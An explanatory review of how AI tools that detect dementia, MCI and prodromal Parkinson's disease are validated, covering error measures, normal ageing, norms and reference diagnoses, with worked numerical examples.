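# Validating AI tools that detect cognitive or motor decline in older people: precision, false alarms and normal ageing

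## What the tools do and how their errors are counted

Tools for detecting cognitive or motor decline are computer programs that use a record of what an older person does, such as a minute of speech or a week of wrist movements, to estimate how likely that person is to have a particular brain disease. Most rely on machine learning. Developers supply examples from people whom doctors have already diagnosed, and the program finds the features that go with each diagnosis. Validation means testing how far the estimate can be trusted. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (Byeon, 2026) collected 71 studies of programs for this one condition. The studies had between 18 and 51,269 participants and reported accuracy from 62% to 100%, and most research groups had no data from outside their own source to test on. Readers need to know what each group counted, and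 in whom, to interpret these accuracy figures.

Dementia is a loss of memory, language or other mental abilities severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Alzheimer's disease, in which abnormal proteins build up in the brain, accounts for 60–70% of cases, according to *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion*. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia. People with MCI still live independently, but their tests show a greater loss of mental ability than expected for their age. About 10–15% of them progress to Alzheimer's disease each year, compared with 1–2% of the general population, according to Byeon.

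Parkinson's disease slows movement, stiffens the muscles and often causes a tremor. Doctors usually diagnose it only after substantial damage to the nervous system (*Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, 2026), which is why researchers are interested in isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder. The muscles normally go slack in REM sleep, the phase of vivid dreaming, but in people with this disorder they do not, and the sleeper acts out dreams by kicking or shouting. "Isolated" means that no diagnosed neurological disease accounts for it. *Isolated REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* (Cesari, Brink‐Kjaer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an early, or prodromal, stage of Parkinson's disease and two related disorders, and it can precede their first symptoms by up to 20 years. Confirming the disorder takes a night in a sleep laboratory with video and muscle recordings,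 so a cheap substitute would be valuable.

### From a recording to a flag

Speech tools need the least equipment. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026), in *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, used transcripts of people describing a drawing of a kitchen scene. Their program computes 43 features of each transcript, such as the rate of pauses and the number of nouns. A statistical model then combines eight of these features into a score between 0 and 1, and the program flags anyone whose score is above a set threshold. Despite the word "early" in the title, the researchers note that most of the patients had established Alzheimer's disease. The patients averaged 19.9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard short test of cognition, against 29.1 for the healthy group.

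Motion sensors yield a much longer record. In *ActiTect*, Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026) looked for REM sleep behaviour disorder with a wrist-worn accelerometer, which records changes in speed and direction. Participants wore it for about a week. The program identifies when the wearer was asleep, describes their movements, including how strong they were and whether they came in bursts, and gives each night a probability. It then combines the nights into one risk score per person and applies a threshold. Gait tools analyse walking. One Spanish set-up in the review *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson's disease* used 16 body-worn sensors while volunteers walked at their usual pace, at a fast pace, and while doing a second task.

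Tablet and phone tests resemble traditional memory tests but don't need an examiner. *Primary care detection of Alzheimer’s disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes BioCog, an 11-minute battery in which people learn and recall ten words, do a timed processing-speed task and answer questions about the date. The final model estimates the probability of cognitive impairment from the person's age and five results from the word and speed tasks. *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (König, Tröger and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a phone test in which an automated caller asks the person to learn a word list and to name as many animals as possible in a minute. Software then combines 70 features of the recorded speech into one score.

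Programs that read existing medical notes don't require the patient to do anything. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system of five cooperating language-model programs, which its developers tested on more than 3,300 routine notes from 200 patients. Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, looked only for written mentions of memory concerns in the notes of 15,750 older people with normal test results. Their language models label each passage yes or no, without a score.

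### Counting the errors in a study of 40 people

Suppose a research group tests a tool on 20 patients with one of these conditions and 20 healthy controls, who do not have it. The group already has a reference diagnosis for all 40 people, which it treats as the truth when scoring the tool. The tool flags 15 people, all of them patients.

| | Patients | Healthy controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
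| Flagged | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The five patients in the second row are missed cases. A healthy person in the first row would be a false alarm, and here there are none. Three percentages follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged: 20 of 20, or 100%.
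- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 15 of 15, or 100%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. The researchers set prevalence at one half here by recruiting 20 people with the condition and 20 without. All three percentages have wide confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data, because groups of 20 are small. Many papers also report overall accuracy, here 35 correct out of 40, or 87.5%, but that figure doesn't show that all five errors were missed cases.

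In *Physiological Signatures Derived from Wrist Accelerometry Improve Detection of Isolated REM Sleep*, Brink-Kjaer, Abildgaard and colleagues (2026) combined wrist data with a questionnaire and reported 72% sensitivity with no observed false positives.

The table shows the tool's results at one threshold. If the group had lowered the threshold, the tool might have flagged 18 of the patients and 4 of the controls, giving 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity and 82% precision (18 out of 22). Mekulu and colleagues report a similar trade-off for their speech model. It had 90% sensitivity and 65% specificity at a threshold of 0.37, and specificity fell to 55% at 0.25. A second filter has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues first ran a small language model over their notes, with 97.8% sensitivity and 64.7% precision, then passed only its positive answers to a stronger model. Precision rose to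 93.5%, and sensitivity fell by about two points.

Researchers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to describe a tool without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented study has 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs. All 15 flagged patients scored above the threshold and every control scored below it, so the patient scored higher than the control in 300 pairs. The other 100 pairs involve the five missed patients, and the table doesn't show whether they scored above or below the controls. If those five scored below every control, the AUC is 300/400, or 0.75. If they scored above every control and the threshold was too high, it is 1. If their scores are randomly mixed with those of the controls, it is about 0.875.

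A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee accurate flags. In one Danish group of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls, Bertram and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.96 for detecting the sleep disorder, but a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of only 0.78. The scores ranked people well, but the researchers had set the threshold using the group on which they built the tool, and it suited the Danish group poorly.

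### Testing on people the program has not met

A program with many adjustable parts and few examples can learn incidental features of those examples, such as one patient's cough or the room where the controls sat. Its results on its training data, the examples it learned from, are therefore almost no evidence of how well it works on new people. Developers hold back some people's data as test data. Mekulu and colleagues trained on 80% of their data and tested on the remaining 20%.

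If a study of 40 people holds out a fifth of them for testing, the test group has only eight people, perhaps four patients and four controls, and detecting one more or one fewer patient changes sensitivity by 25 percentage points. Small studies usually use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers divide the 40 people into five groups of eight, train the program on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. Each person's score then comes from a version of the program that was not trained on their data. The method overestimates accuracy if information about the test people gets into the training, for instance when researchers choose the features after looking at all 40.

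Choosing the threshold is part of training too. Mekulu and colleagues chose theirs on the test set itself to reach at least 90% sensitivity, so only the 65% specificity is informative, and it is somewhat optimistic. Tideman and colleagues fixed BioCog's threshold at 0.575 on 223 memory clinic patients, then applied the model and threshold unchanged to people who had sought help for cognitive symptoms at 19 primary care centres. The AUC fell from 0.96 in the clinic to 0.93 among 403 primary care patients. Sensitivity fell from 89% to 88%, specificity from 89% to 82%, and precision from 91% to 87%.

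That second step is external validation, which means testing a finished tool on people from a different place or study than those it was built on. The ActiTect project took one tool through the whole sequence. Its AUC was 0.95 in cross-validation on 78 people and 0.86 in a blinded test on 31 more people at the same site. It was 0.84 at Oxford (113 recordings from 103 people) and 0.94 at the Danish centre (57 recordings from 31 people). I would not read the Danish figure as a recovery in performance, since only three of the 31 people there were healthy controls.

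 the accelerometers in all these groups were also of one model, so the outside tests changed the people and the place but not the equipment.

Speech tools can lose more performance on new data. In *SpeechDETECT*, a model's AUC fell from 0.80 on recordings from its home collection to 0.70 on another collection of shorter clips from four different speaking tasks. In *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) trace such losses to changes in microphones, scanners and languages, to a different mix of healthy and ill people, and to clinics that apply different diagnostic criteria. Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Mass General Brigham reports that its note-reading system had 91% sensitivity in balanced testing and 62% under real-world conditions, where a third of the patients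 were positive; specificity was 98%. Out of 33 positive patients, the system would miss 12 or 13. According to HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026), the test conditions differed because the developers tuned the system on a balanced set of notes and validated it on an independent set with a realistic mix.

### Measuring, classifying, helping

All of these figures show how correctly the tool classifies people, but it must first measure something dependably. For BioCog, Tideman and colleagues checked that the items within each subtest agree with one another (reliability coefficients of 0.70 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and that the subtests track their paper counterparts (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Both checks concern a single sitting, so they don't show whether a person's score would vary from one month to the next. The equivalent checks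 for a sensor are more physical. Bertram and colleagues reduced the average calibration error of their accelerometers in the training group from 51 thousandths of the force of gravity to about 3. They also found that the program's sleep and waking times differed from participants' diaries by an average of 34 minutes.

The Digital Medicine Society's V3 framework, which König and colleagues cite for their phone score, calls for verification of the sensor, analytical validation of the algorithm, and clinical validation of the result against the condition. It does not cover whether using the tool helps anyone, and the evidence on that is thin. Byeon found that only eight of 71 studies compared the program with physicians. Tideman and colleagues found that BioCog was right about cognitive impairment in 85% of cases, compared with 73% for primary care physicians. They also simulated a pathway in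 which people flagged by BioCog go on to a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, and it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for usual care. A simulation can show who would receive which diagnosis, but to learn whether those people fare better, researchers would have to introduce the tool in some practices and not in others, and follow the patients.

### Three uses

What counts as sufficient evidence depends on how the tool is used. In one-off screening, a clinic or health service tests many people once and sends those flagged for a full examination. The evidence must therefore come from similar people, most of whom are well. Cesari and colleagues warn that questionnaires for REM sleep behaviour disorder flag a possible case in about 5.7% of people in population surveys, whereas sleep laboratories confirm the disorder in close to 1%. The BioCog study, though careful, does not meet this standard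 because it enrolled only people with symptoms whose physician already thought a neurodegenerative disease reasonably possible.

Repeated monitoring follows one person over months or years, often someone who already has a diagnosis. The score has to change when the person gets worse and stay the same when nothing has changed, rather than separate patients from controls. *Clinical Validity of Wrist‐ and Trunk‐Worn Sensor‐Derived Data Models in Parkinson’s Disease* compared sensor outputs with a standard rating scale and a quality-of-life questionnaire in people who already had Parkinson's disease. This is the right population, but agreement with a rating scale across patients does not prove that the score follows change within one of them. Practice is another problem. Mekulu and colleagues caution that people who describe the same picture repeatedly may learn it.

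Researchers use the tools to choose volunteers for drug trials. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug needs people with early impairment and the disease's proteins in the brain, and confirming the proteins takes a scan or a lumbar puncture. A cheap first filter saves money if enough of the people it passes turn out to qualify. If it misses someone, the trial loses a volunteer, but no one is denied a diagnosis. Several Alzheimer's trials already use the phone score this way, according to König and colleagues, some of whom work for its maker. In their own results, the AUC for telling impaired from unimpaired people was 0.70 in the German cohorts and 0.82 in Swedish primary care. For detecting amyloid, one of the proteins, it was 0.74 in Sweden, 0.69 in Spain and 0.56 in Scotland. The Scottish confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 0.74, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

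## How normal ageing differs from disease

Healthy people think more slowly and balance less well at 82 than they did at 70, so a tool that looks for decline will find some in almost everyone who lives long enough. Its flags are useful only if it can distinguish this ordinary loss from loss caused by disease. The boundary between the two is less sharp than the labels "patient" and "healthy control" suggest.

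### What changes in healthy people

The cleanest way to measure ageing is to test the same people repeatedly. In *Predictors of longitudinal cognitive ageing from age 70 to 82*, Corley, Conte and colleagues (2022) followed the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of 1,091 people in Scotland who were all free of dementia at the start and took the same 13 tests about every three years. The researchers report the losses in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Usually about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

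Processing speed fell by 0.088 standard deviations a year, visuospatial ability (such as copying a pattern with blocks) by 0.054 and memory by 0.028, while verbal ability hardly changed, falling by 0.003. Over twelve years the loss of speed adds up to about one standard deviation, so the average person at 82 is slower than about six in seven of the group were at 70.

The memory figure is probably too small. Average story recall rose from 71.4 to 74.3 points between the first two sittings. The stories are easy to remember, and some of the weaker scorers had dropped out by the second sitting. Only 431 people attended all five. Corley and colleagues used a statistical method that includes people who came only once, but this only partly corrects for the dropouts.

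*Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* gives the same order of losses per decade: 0.31 standard deviations for visuospatial ability, 0.20 for memory of events and 0.02 for general knowledge, all speeding up with age. In the same study, people born a decade later scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher on memory, even after the analysis adjusted for their longer schooling. Comparing 60-year-olds with 80-year-olds in a single round of testing therefore mixes decline with differences between generations, and could roughly double the apparent loss of memory. The same caution applies to *Memory-related default–executive coupling across the lifespan*, in which memory scores are already lower from about age 30.

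In *Patterns of cognitive and motor decline in Alzheimer’s Disease (AD) and ageing*, Beccherle, Amato and colleagues (2026) tested the movement of 333 healthy Italians aged 60 and over in a single round of 17 short tasks. Balance on one foot or on tiptoe was worse in people in their seventies than in those in their sixties, and worse again after 80. Walking and slow running declined after 80. Aiming and kicking with the foot did not decline until about 90. The examiners also bent each person's joints to feel for resistance, and found no more stiffness in the oldest people than in the youngest.

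Healthy older people tend to walk more slowly, with shorter steps and more variation from one step to the next. A body-worn sensor picks up these changes, but a test battery that grades walking by whether someone needs a stick will miss the smaller ones. The voice also becomes breathier and less steady with age, because the vocal folds thin and stiffen and the breath weakens, and many people speak more slowly and pause more often. A speech program that counts pauses can therefore learn to detect age instead of disease.

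### What marks disease

Decline is usually faster in disease than in normal ageing. About 28% of the Lothian group carried APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Carriers' memory declined by 0.072 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.010 for people without the variant. Some carriers were presumably in the early stages of the disease, so the group's average for "normal" memory loss would include some of its effects.

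The pattern of loss also differs. Beccherle and colleagues compared 89 people with Alzheimer's disease, sorted into four stages by Mini-Mental State Examination score, with 132 healthy people aged 75 to 84.

| | Healthy ageing | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal memory | Lower only in the late eighties than in the late sixties | Lower from the very mild stage |
| Knowing the date and time | Holds until about 80 | Lower from the very mild stage, and clearly worse by the mild stage |
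| Knowledge of body parts | Falls in the seventies | Lower than in healthy people only from the moderate stage |
| Balance and movement overall | Falls from about 75 | Lower than in healthy people only from the moderate stage |
| Stiff joints | No change with age | Stiffer from the very mild stage |

In this sample, a healthy person of 80 is more likely to wobble on one foot than to lose track of the date, while the reverse is true in early Alzheimer's disease. A tool that measures only balance or gait would therefore detect few signs of early Alzheimer's, but it could be more useful for Parkinson's disease, which affects movement first.

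The stiffness finding is the most surprising and the least secure. The examiners judged resistance by hand and knew who was a patient. Stiffness did not increase from one stage to the next, which is odd for a symptom of a progressive disease. Only 3 of the 15 very mild patients with exercise data were physically active, compared with 87 of 127 healthy people, so inactivity could explain part of the difference. Beccherle and colleagues also could not rule out diabetes or early movement disorders. The groups were small, and one walking task distinguished the 19 very mild patients from the healthy group but not the 30 mild patients, which looks like chance.

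Loss of independence matters more to patients than any test score, and doctors use it to separate dementia from MCI. Beccherle and colleagues counted lost abilities on two scales. On the scale for complex tasks, such as shopping and handling money, the median number lost was zero for healthy people, two for patients at the very mild stage and four for those at the moderate stage. On the scale for basic tasks, such as washing and dressing, losses became typical only at the moderate stage. However, the scales do not record the cause of a loss, and some healthy people had also lost the ability to do several complex tasks.

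### Scores as distances from the average

Healthy people also decline with age, so a raw score means little without the person's age. Psychologists use norms, tables or formulas built from the scores of a healthy reference group. The usual calculation takes the person's score, subtracts the average for people of the same age and education, and divides by that group's standard deviation. If a woman recalls 14 words, and people of her age and education recall 20 on average with a standard deviation of 4, her standardised score is (14 − 20) / 4 = −1.5.

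Researchers on mild cognitive impairment (MCI) often treat a test score as impaired if it is more than 1.5 standard deviations below average. If scores follow a normal distribution, 6.7% of healthy people fall below that cutoff on any one test. A cutoff of 2 standard deviations would lower this to 2.3% but miss more people who are ill.

Healthy people are much more likely to have at least one low score when they take several tests. The chance that a healthy person scores above the cutoff on one test is 0.933. On ten independent tests, the chance of scoring above it every time is 0.933 to the power of ten, or 0.50, so half of all healthy people would have at least one low score. In practice, people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so low scores are concentrated in fewer people. If every pair of the ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, about 30% of healthy people would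 have at least one low score, which is still more than four times the rate for a single test. With ten independent tests, requiring two low scores instead of one would reduce the share of healthy people flagged from 50% to 14%.

In *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability*, McDowell, Tamburri and colleagues (2024) tested 259 volunteers in Victoria, Canada, who were worried about their memory or thinking but had no neurological diagnosis. The researchers counted anyone who scored 1.5 standard deviations or more below average on any one of five tests as impaired. This rule flagged 30% of the volunteers. It would flag 29% of healthy people if the five tests were independent, and about 21% if they correlated at 0.5. Some of the volunteers surely had a real impairment, but a good part of the 30% would be expected even in a group with no disease.

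### Where norms mislead

A low score can also reflect a lifelong level of ability. Most of the Lothian group had taken an intelligence test at age 11. Corley and colleagues found that this childhood score strongly predicted general mental ability at 70 (a standardised coefficient of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match) but did not reliably predict how fast that ability then declined. Years of schooling followed the same pattern. A cut-off based on one day's testing therefore flags many people who never scored high and misses able people who have declined a great deal. This is the main argument for comparing people with their own past results, as Sahakyan and Elvevåg (2026) propose in *From population norms to personalized trajectories*.

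Norms that allow for education correct part of this, often crudely. McDowell and colleagues used two education bands, up to 12 years and 13 or more, and two age bands that divide at 75. A person of 88 who left school at 11 is therefore held to the same norm as a person of 76 who finished secondary school. Even after the correction, the people flagged had less schooling than the rest, 14.2 years against 15.6. Bands this wide would produce the same gap even if education gave the brain no protection, though it may give some.

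Norms from one population also often fit another poorly. The volunteers in Victoria averaged 15 years of education, while the healthy Italians whom Beccherle and colleagues matched to their patients averaged eight. Judged by Canadian norms, many of those Italians would probably be classed as impaired. Timed animal naming, defining words and recalling a story are also harder in a second language, and comparing people with native speakers makes that difficulty look like a deficit. McDowell and colleagues excluded people who were not fluent in English, so their results don't show how such people would be classified under such norms.

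Norms can also be too lenient. If people born a decade later score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on memory tests at the same age, a memory norm from twenty years ago is about half a standard deviation too low for today's 75-year-olds, and some who are ill will score as normal.

Norms also need to be based on enough people. Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, used brain scans to test how many are needed. They built norms for the size of 167 brain regions, given age and sex, from groups of between 5 and 692 healthy people. They applied each norm to the same 167 Alzheimer's patients. A region counted as abnormally small if it was more than 1.96 standard deviations below the expected size, as any given region is in 2.5% of healthy people.

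With the full reference group, 30.5% of the patients (51) had an abnormally small left hippocampus, a structure central to memory. With 25 people in the reference group, the figure from the same scans was 8.4% (14 patients). The 8.4% comes from a single example draw, and other draws gave 24.0% with 50 people, 30.5% with 75 and 34.7% with 100. The figure for the left amygdala, a neighbouring structure, varied more, from 0% with 25 people to 41.3% with 50, compared with 28.1% with the full group.

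The norms' overall fit to healthy people levelled off once the reference group reached about 200 people. However, when that group contained too many younger people, the norms overstated abnormality in older ones, and adding more people corrected this only slowly. Starting from a norm that already contained 42,747 British scans reduced the number of local people needed to about 50, but even with all 692 local people, the adapted norm found an abnormal left hippocampus in only 17.4% of the patients.

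The AUC for telling patients from healthy people reached its final value of 0.86 with a reference group of only about 15. A tool can therefore rank patients above controls quite well while its result for any individual still depends on who is in the reference group. The invented study's 20 healthy controls might be enough for a rough estimate of the AUC, but they are far too few to define what is normal.

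### People with MCI who later test as normal

Doctors introduced the idea of MCI to find people on the way to dementia, but many people with MCI never develop it. McDowell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which 5–10% of people with MCI developed dementia each year, noticeably fewer than Byeon's estimate for Alzheimer's disease alone. Canevelli, Grande and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous Reversion of Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognition*, pooled 25 studies that followed people with MCI for at least two years, and found that 18% had returned to normal. The figure was 8% in studies that recruited from clinics and 25% in studies of the general population. People go to a clinic because they or their families have noticed something wrong, so MCI patients at a clinic are more likely to be ill than people whose MCI is found by testing the general population.

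Surveys in the Japanese town of Hisayama are unusually complete, with more than 90% of residents aged 65 and over taking part in each one. In *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025) followed 380 cases of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) there, which psychiatrists had diagnosed after detailed testing. Five years later, 31.3% tested as normal, 26.8% still had MCI, 27.9% had dementia and 14.0% had died. Among those under 75, 51.2% had returned to normal, compared with 21.8% of those aged 75 or over.

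People who return to normal do not always stay normal. Of the Hisayama residents who had reverted by the first follow-up, 48.1% were still normal five years later, 32.7% had MCI again and 5.8% had dementia. In Victoria, 52 of the 77 volunteers whom the rule flagged at the start tested as normal at some later visit, but 29 of them later failed again.

Some people who score in the range for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and later score as normal have really recovered, for instance from depression, poor sleep or an illness, but much of the change is probably measurement error. A person close to the cut-off can score on either side of it from one day to the next, and a group selected for low scores will on average score higher the next time, even if nothing changes in between. *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment* describes a trial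 in which every participant scored in the MCI range on a short test at the start, and 55% had left that range six months later. The rates did not differ significantly between the four combinations of training and diet, but every participant received some version of both, so the trial cannot show how many would have left the range without any help.

Severity at the start is the best guide to who will stay impaired. In Victoria, people with low scores on two or more tests were more likely to remain impaired at every visit. *Factors Predicting Reversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognitive Functioning* reports that in a population study in Sydney, 66 of 223 people with MCI tested as normal two years later. Reversion was less likely when several abilities were impaired, or when a relative or friend had also noticed a problem. This instability limits validation, because a program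 that flags a 70-year-old with MCI is credited with a correct detection even though there is an even chance that the person will test as normal five years later.

### Brain changes without symptoms

The abnormal proteins of Alzheimer's disease show up in scans, spinal fluid and blood, but these biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) do not reliably separate disease from normal ageing, because they are common in old people who function well. *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) reports that pathologists often find Alzheimer changes in the brains of old people who died without any mental decline. In research cohorts, 17% of people with normal cognition and abnormal amyloid, but no other abnormal marker, progressed to mild cognitive impairment (MCI) within six years. A man of 65 with abnormal amyloid has an estimated 21.9% lifetime risk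 of Alzheimer's dementia. That is only 1.7 times the risk of a man without it, which implies a risk of about 13% for the second man.

Two expert groups have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence about whether someone without symptoms can have Alzheimer's disease. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the Alzheimer's Association, defines the disease by its biology. One abnormal result on a "Core 1" biomarker, a class that includes amyloid scans and certain spinal-fluid and blood tests, is enough for a diagnosis, even without symptoms. Dubois and colleagues, writing for the International Working Group, require symptoms as well. They would call most people with abnormal biomarkers and normal cognition "at risk", and reserve "presymptomatic" for a smaller group whose pattern of biomarkers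 shows that symptoms are close.

*The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* gives several reasons for defining the disease by its biology. Drugs that act on the disease process now exist, blood tests have made the biology easier to measure, and other diseases can cause the same symptoms, so symptoms alone cannot identify Alzheimer's. Supporters of the definition compare the early stage to a small cancer, which doctors diagnose and treat before the patient feels anything. Dubois and colleagues accept that comparison for rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's and for Down syndrome, where nearly everyone with the brain changes eventually develops symptoms. For everyone else, they prefer to compare amyloid with cholesterol, which doctors treat as a risk factor for a heart attack. They add that as tests for other abnormal proteins arrive, the biological approach could lead to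 a healthy person being diagnosed with two or three brain diseases at once.

The two groups differ less in practice than the argument suggests, since both diagnose people who have typical symptoms and abnormal biomarkers, and the Association's criteria do not recommend testing people without symptoms. The argument is not new either, as three groups have revised the criteria nine times since 2007, according to *Changing definitions of disease*. But Jack and Frisoni (2026), who take opposite sides, agree in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* that the differences are not "just semantics". The main disagreement is whether a diagnosis should describe the state of the brain or the person's prospects. *From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's opinion, judges the International Working Group's position more prudent for everyday practice, and the 21.9% figure supports that view.

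The choice determines which of the people a tool flags count as false alarms. At its lower threshold, the tool in the invented study flags 18 of the 20 patients and 4 of the 20 healthy controls. Suppose that all the patients have symptoms and abnormal biomarkers, and that blood tests then find abnormal biomarkers in five controls, including three the tool had flagged.

| | Symptoms and biomarkers required | Biomarkers alone |
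|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 20 | 25 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 21 |
| False alarms | 4 | 1 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% |
| Specificity | 80% | 93% |
| Precision | 82% | 95% |

The tool flags the same 22 people in both columns, but the biomarker definition reclassifies three false alarms as early detections, which raises precision by 13 percentage points. The definition can also lower the tool's measured performance. At the higher threshold, where the tool flags 15 patients and no controls, five unflagged controls become missed cases and sensitivity falls from 75% to 60%.

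A program that analyses speech or walking can detect amyloid only through its effects on behaviour. A developer who adopts the biological definition of Alzheimer's disease therefore needs the tool to detect a disease that may not yet have changed anything it can record. If the three flagged controls are 65-year-old men, their diagnoses are correct under this definition, but more than three in four men like them will never develop Alzheimer's dementia.

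## The diagnosis a tool is scored against

Once a study has a definition of a disease, it still needs a way to apply that definition to each participant. The result is the reference diagnosis, and sensitivity, specificity and precision are all calculated by comparing the tool's flags with it. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, recommends that developers use the best available method for determining who has the condition, and apply it without regard to the new test's result. Where no such method exists, the guidance replaces the terms sensitivity and specificity with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

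### Where reference diagnoses come from

Even in the most careful studies, where specialists examine everyone, the specialists can disagree. In *Sensitivity of Nursing Home Cost Comparisons to Method of Dementia Diagnosis Ascertainment*, a neurologist and a psychiatrist judged nursing home residents independently. They disagreed about 526 residents, whose cases went to a panel of five doctors. The researchers then counted the residents who were "difficult to diagnose" as not having dementia. If a tool had flagged one of these residents, it would have been scored as a false alarm, although nobody had ruled out dementia.

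A cut-off on a short test is cheaper and applies the same rule to everyone, but it has the same weaknesses as norms, and a person's label can change from one sitting to the next, as often happens with MCI. The result of a short test can also differ from a doctor's notes without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues searched for memory concerns in notes from the year before a normal test result. A person with such a note is healthy according to the test, even though the recorded concern may mean they are an early case.

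Large studies often use billing codes, the standard codes that doctors enter to claim payment. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, compared the codes in claims to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, with the results of a national survey. The codes identified 50% of the people with dementia, with 97% specificity. That share ranged from 36% in the Pacific states to 60% in part of the South, and the people the codes missed were younger and healthier than those they identified. The survey also classified people without an examination, using a formula that turns test answers and background facts into a probability of dementia. Researchers had fitted that formula to only 856 people with formal assessments.

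*Adolescent Cognitive Aptitudes and Later-in-Life Alzheimer Disease and Related Disorders* cites an older evaluation that compared Medicare codes with clinical assessments and found 85% sensitivity and 89% specificity for dementia. When Gianattasio and colleagues tried a wider list of codes, their sensitivity rose only to 59%, so most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the people studied and the diagnosis used for comparison. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (2026) reports that, across all kinds of illness, the middle half of estimates runs from 44% to 91% for sensitivity and from 90% to 99.6% for specificity. A code is therefore fairly good evidence of disease, but codes miss enough cases that lacking one is weak evidence of health.

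Hospital records have the same fault. Lusk, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Dementia and Parkinson’s disease diagnoses in electronic health records*, linked the records of 101,980 patients of a North Carolina health system to their Medicare claims. The hospital's coded entries and prescriptions identified 56.1% of the people with dementia in the claims and 76.1% of those with Parkinson's disease, which is easier to see. Some of the people the records missed had presumably been diagnosed elsewhere. Free-text notes can add to the coded entries, but only where a doctor asked about memory and wrote down the answer.

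Researchers can also wait to see who is diagnosed. *CARE-AD*, a system of language-model programs that reads old notes, reached an accuracy of 0.53 ten years before a coded diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. This method treats anyone who dies undiagnosed or never sees a specialist as healthy. It also dates the disease from its first appearance in the records, which can be years late, as in UK Biobank, a large British research database.

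### Sixty recorded cases out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are impaired, but only 60 of them have a diagnosis in their records, a share close to the one Lusk and colleagues found. A perfect tool would flag exactly those 100. Researchers who scored it against the records would count 60 correct flags and 40 false alarms, and report 60% precision.

A more ordinary tool might flag 54 of the 60 recorded patients but only 26 of the 40 unrecorded ones, who tend to have milder cases. It might also flag 45 of the 900 healthy people.

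| | Perfect tool, true result | Perfect tool, scored against records | Ordinary tool, true result | Ordinary tool, scored against records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 100 | 60 | 80 | 54 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 | 45 | 71 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Precision | 100% | 60% | 64% | 43% |

Scoring against the records understates the ordinary tool's precision and overstates its sensitivity. A larger study would repeat both errors with narrower confidence intervals. A tool that flagged only the 60 recorded patients would score 100% on every measure while missing the 40 people the records leave out, and a program trained on such records learns to flag only the kind of patient who gets recorded.

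In real records, some people without the disease also have a diagnosis code for it. In the survey that Gianattasio and colleagues used, out of every 1,000 people about 60 had both dementia and a code, 60 had dementia without a code, and 27 had a code without dementia. If the survey classified everyone correctly, a perfect tool scored against the codes would have 50% precision and 69% sensitivity.

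### Examining only the people the tool flags

Researchers can find out whether the 40 extra flags are errors by giving the flagged people a full examination. This establishes the tool's precision, but its other accuracy figures will be wrong if the unflagged people don't get the same examination.

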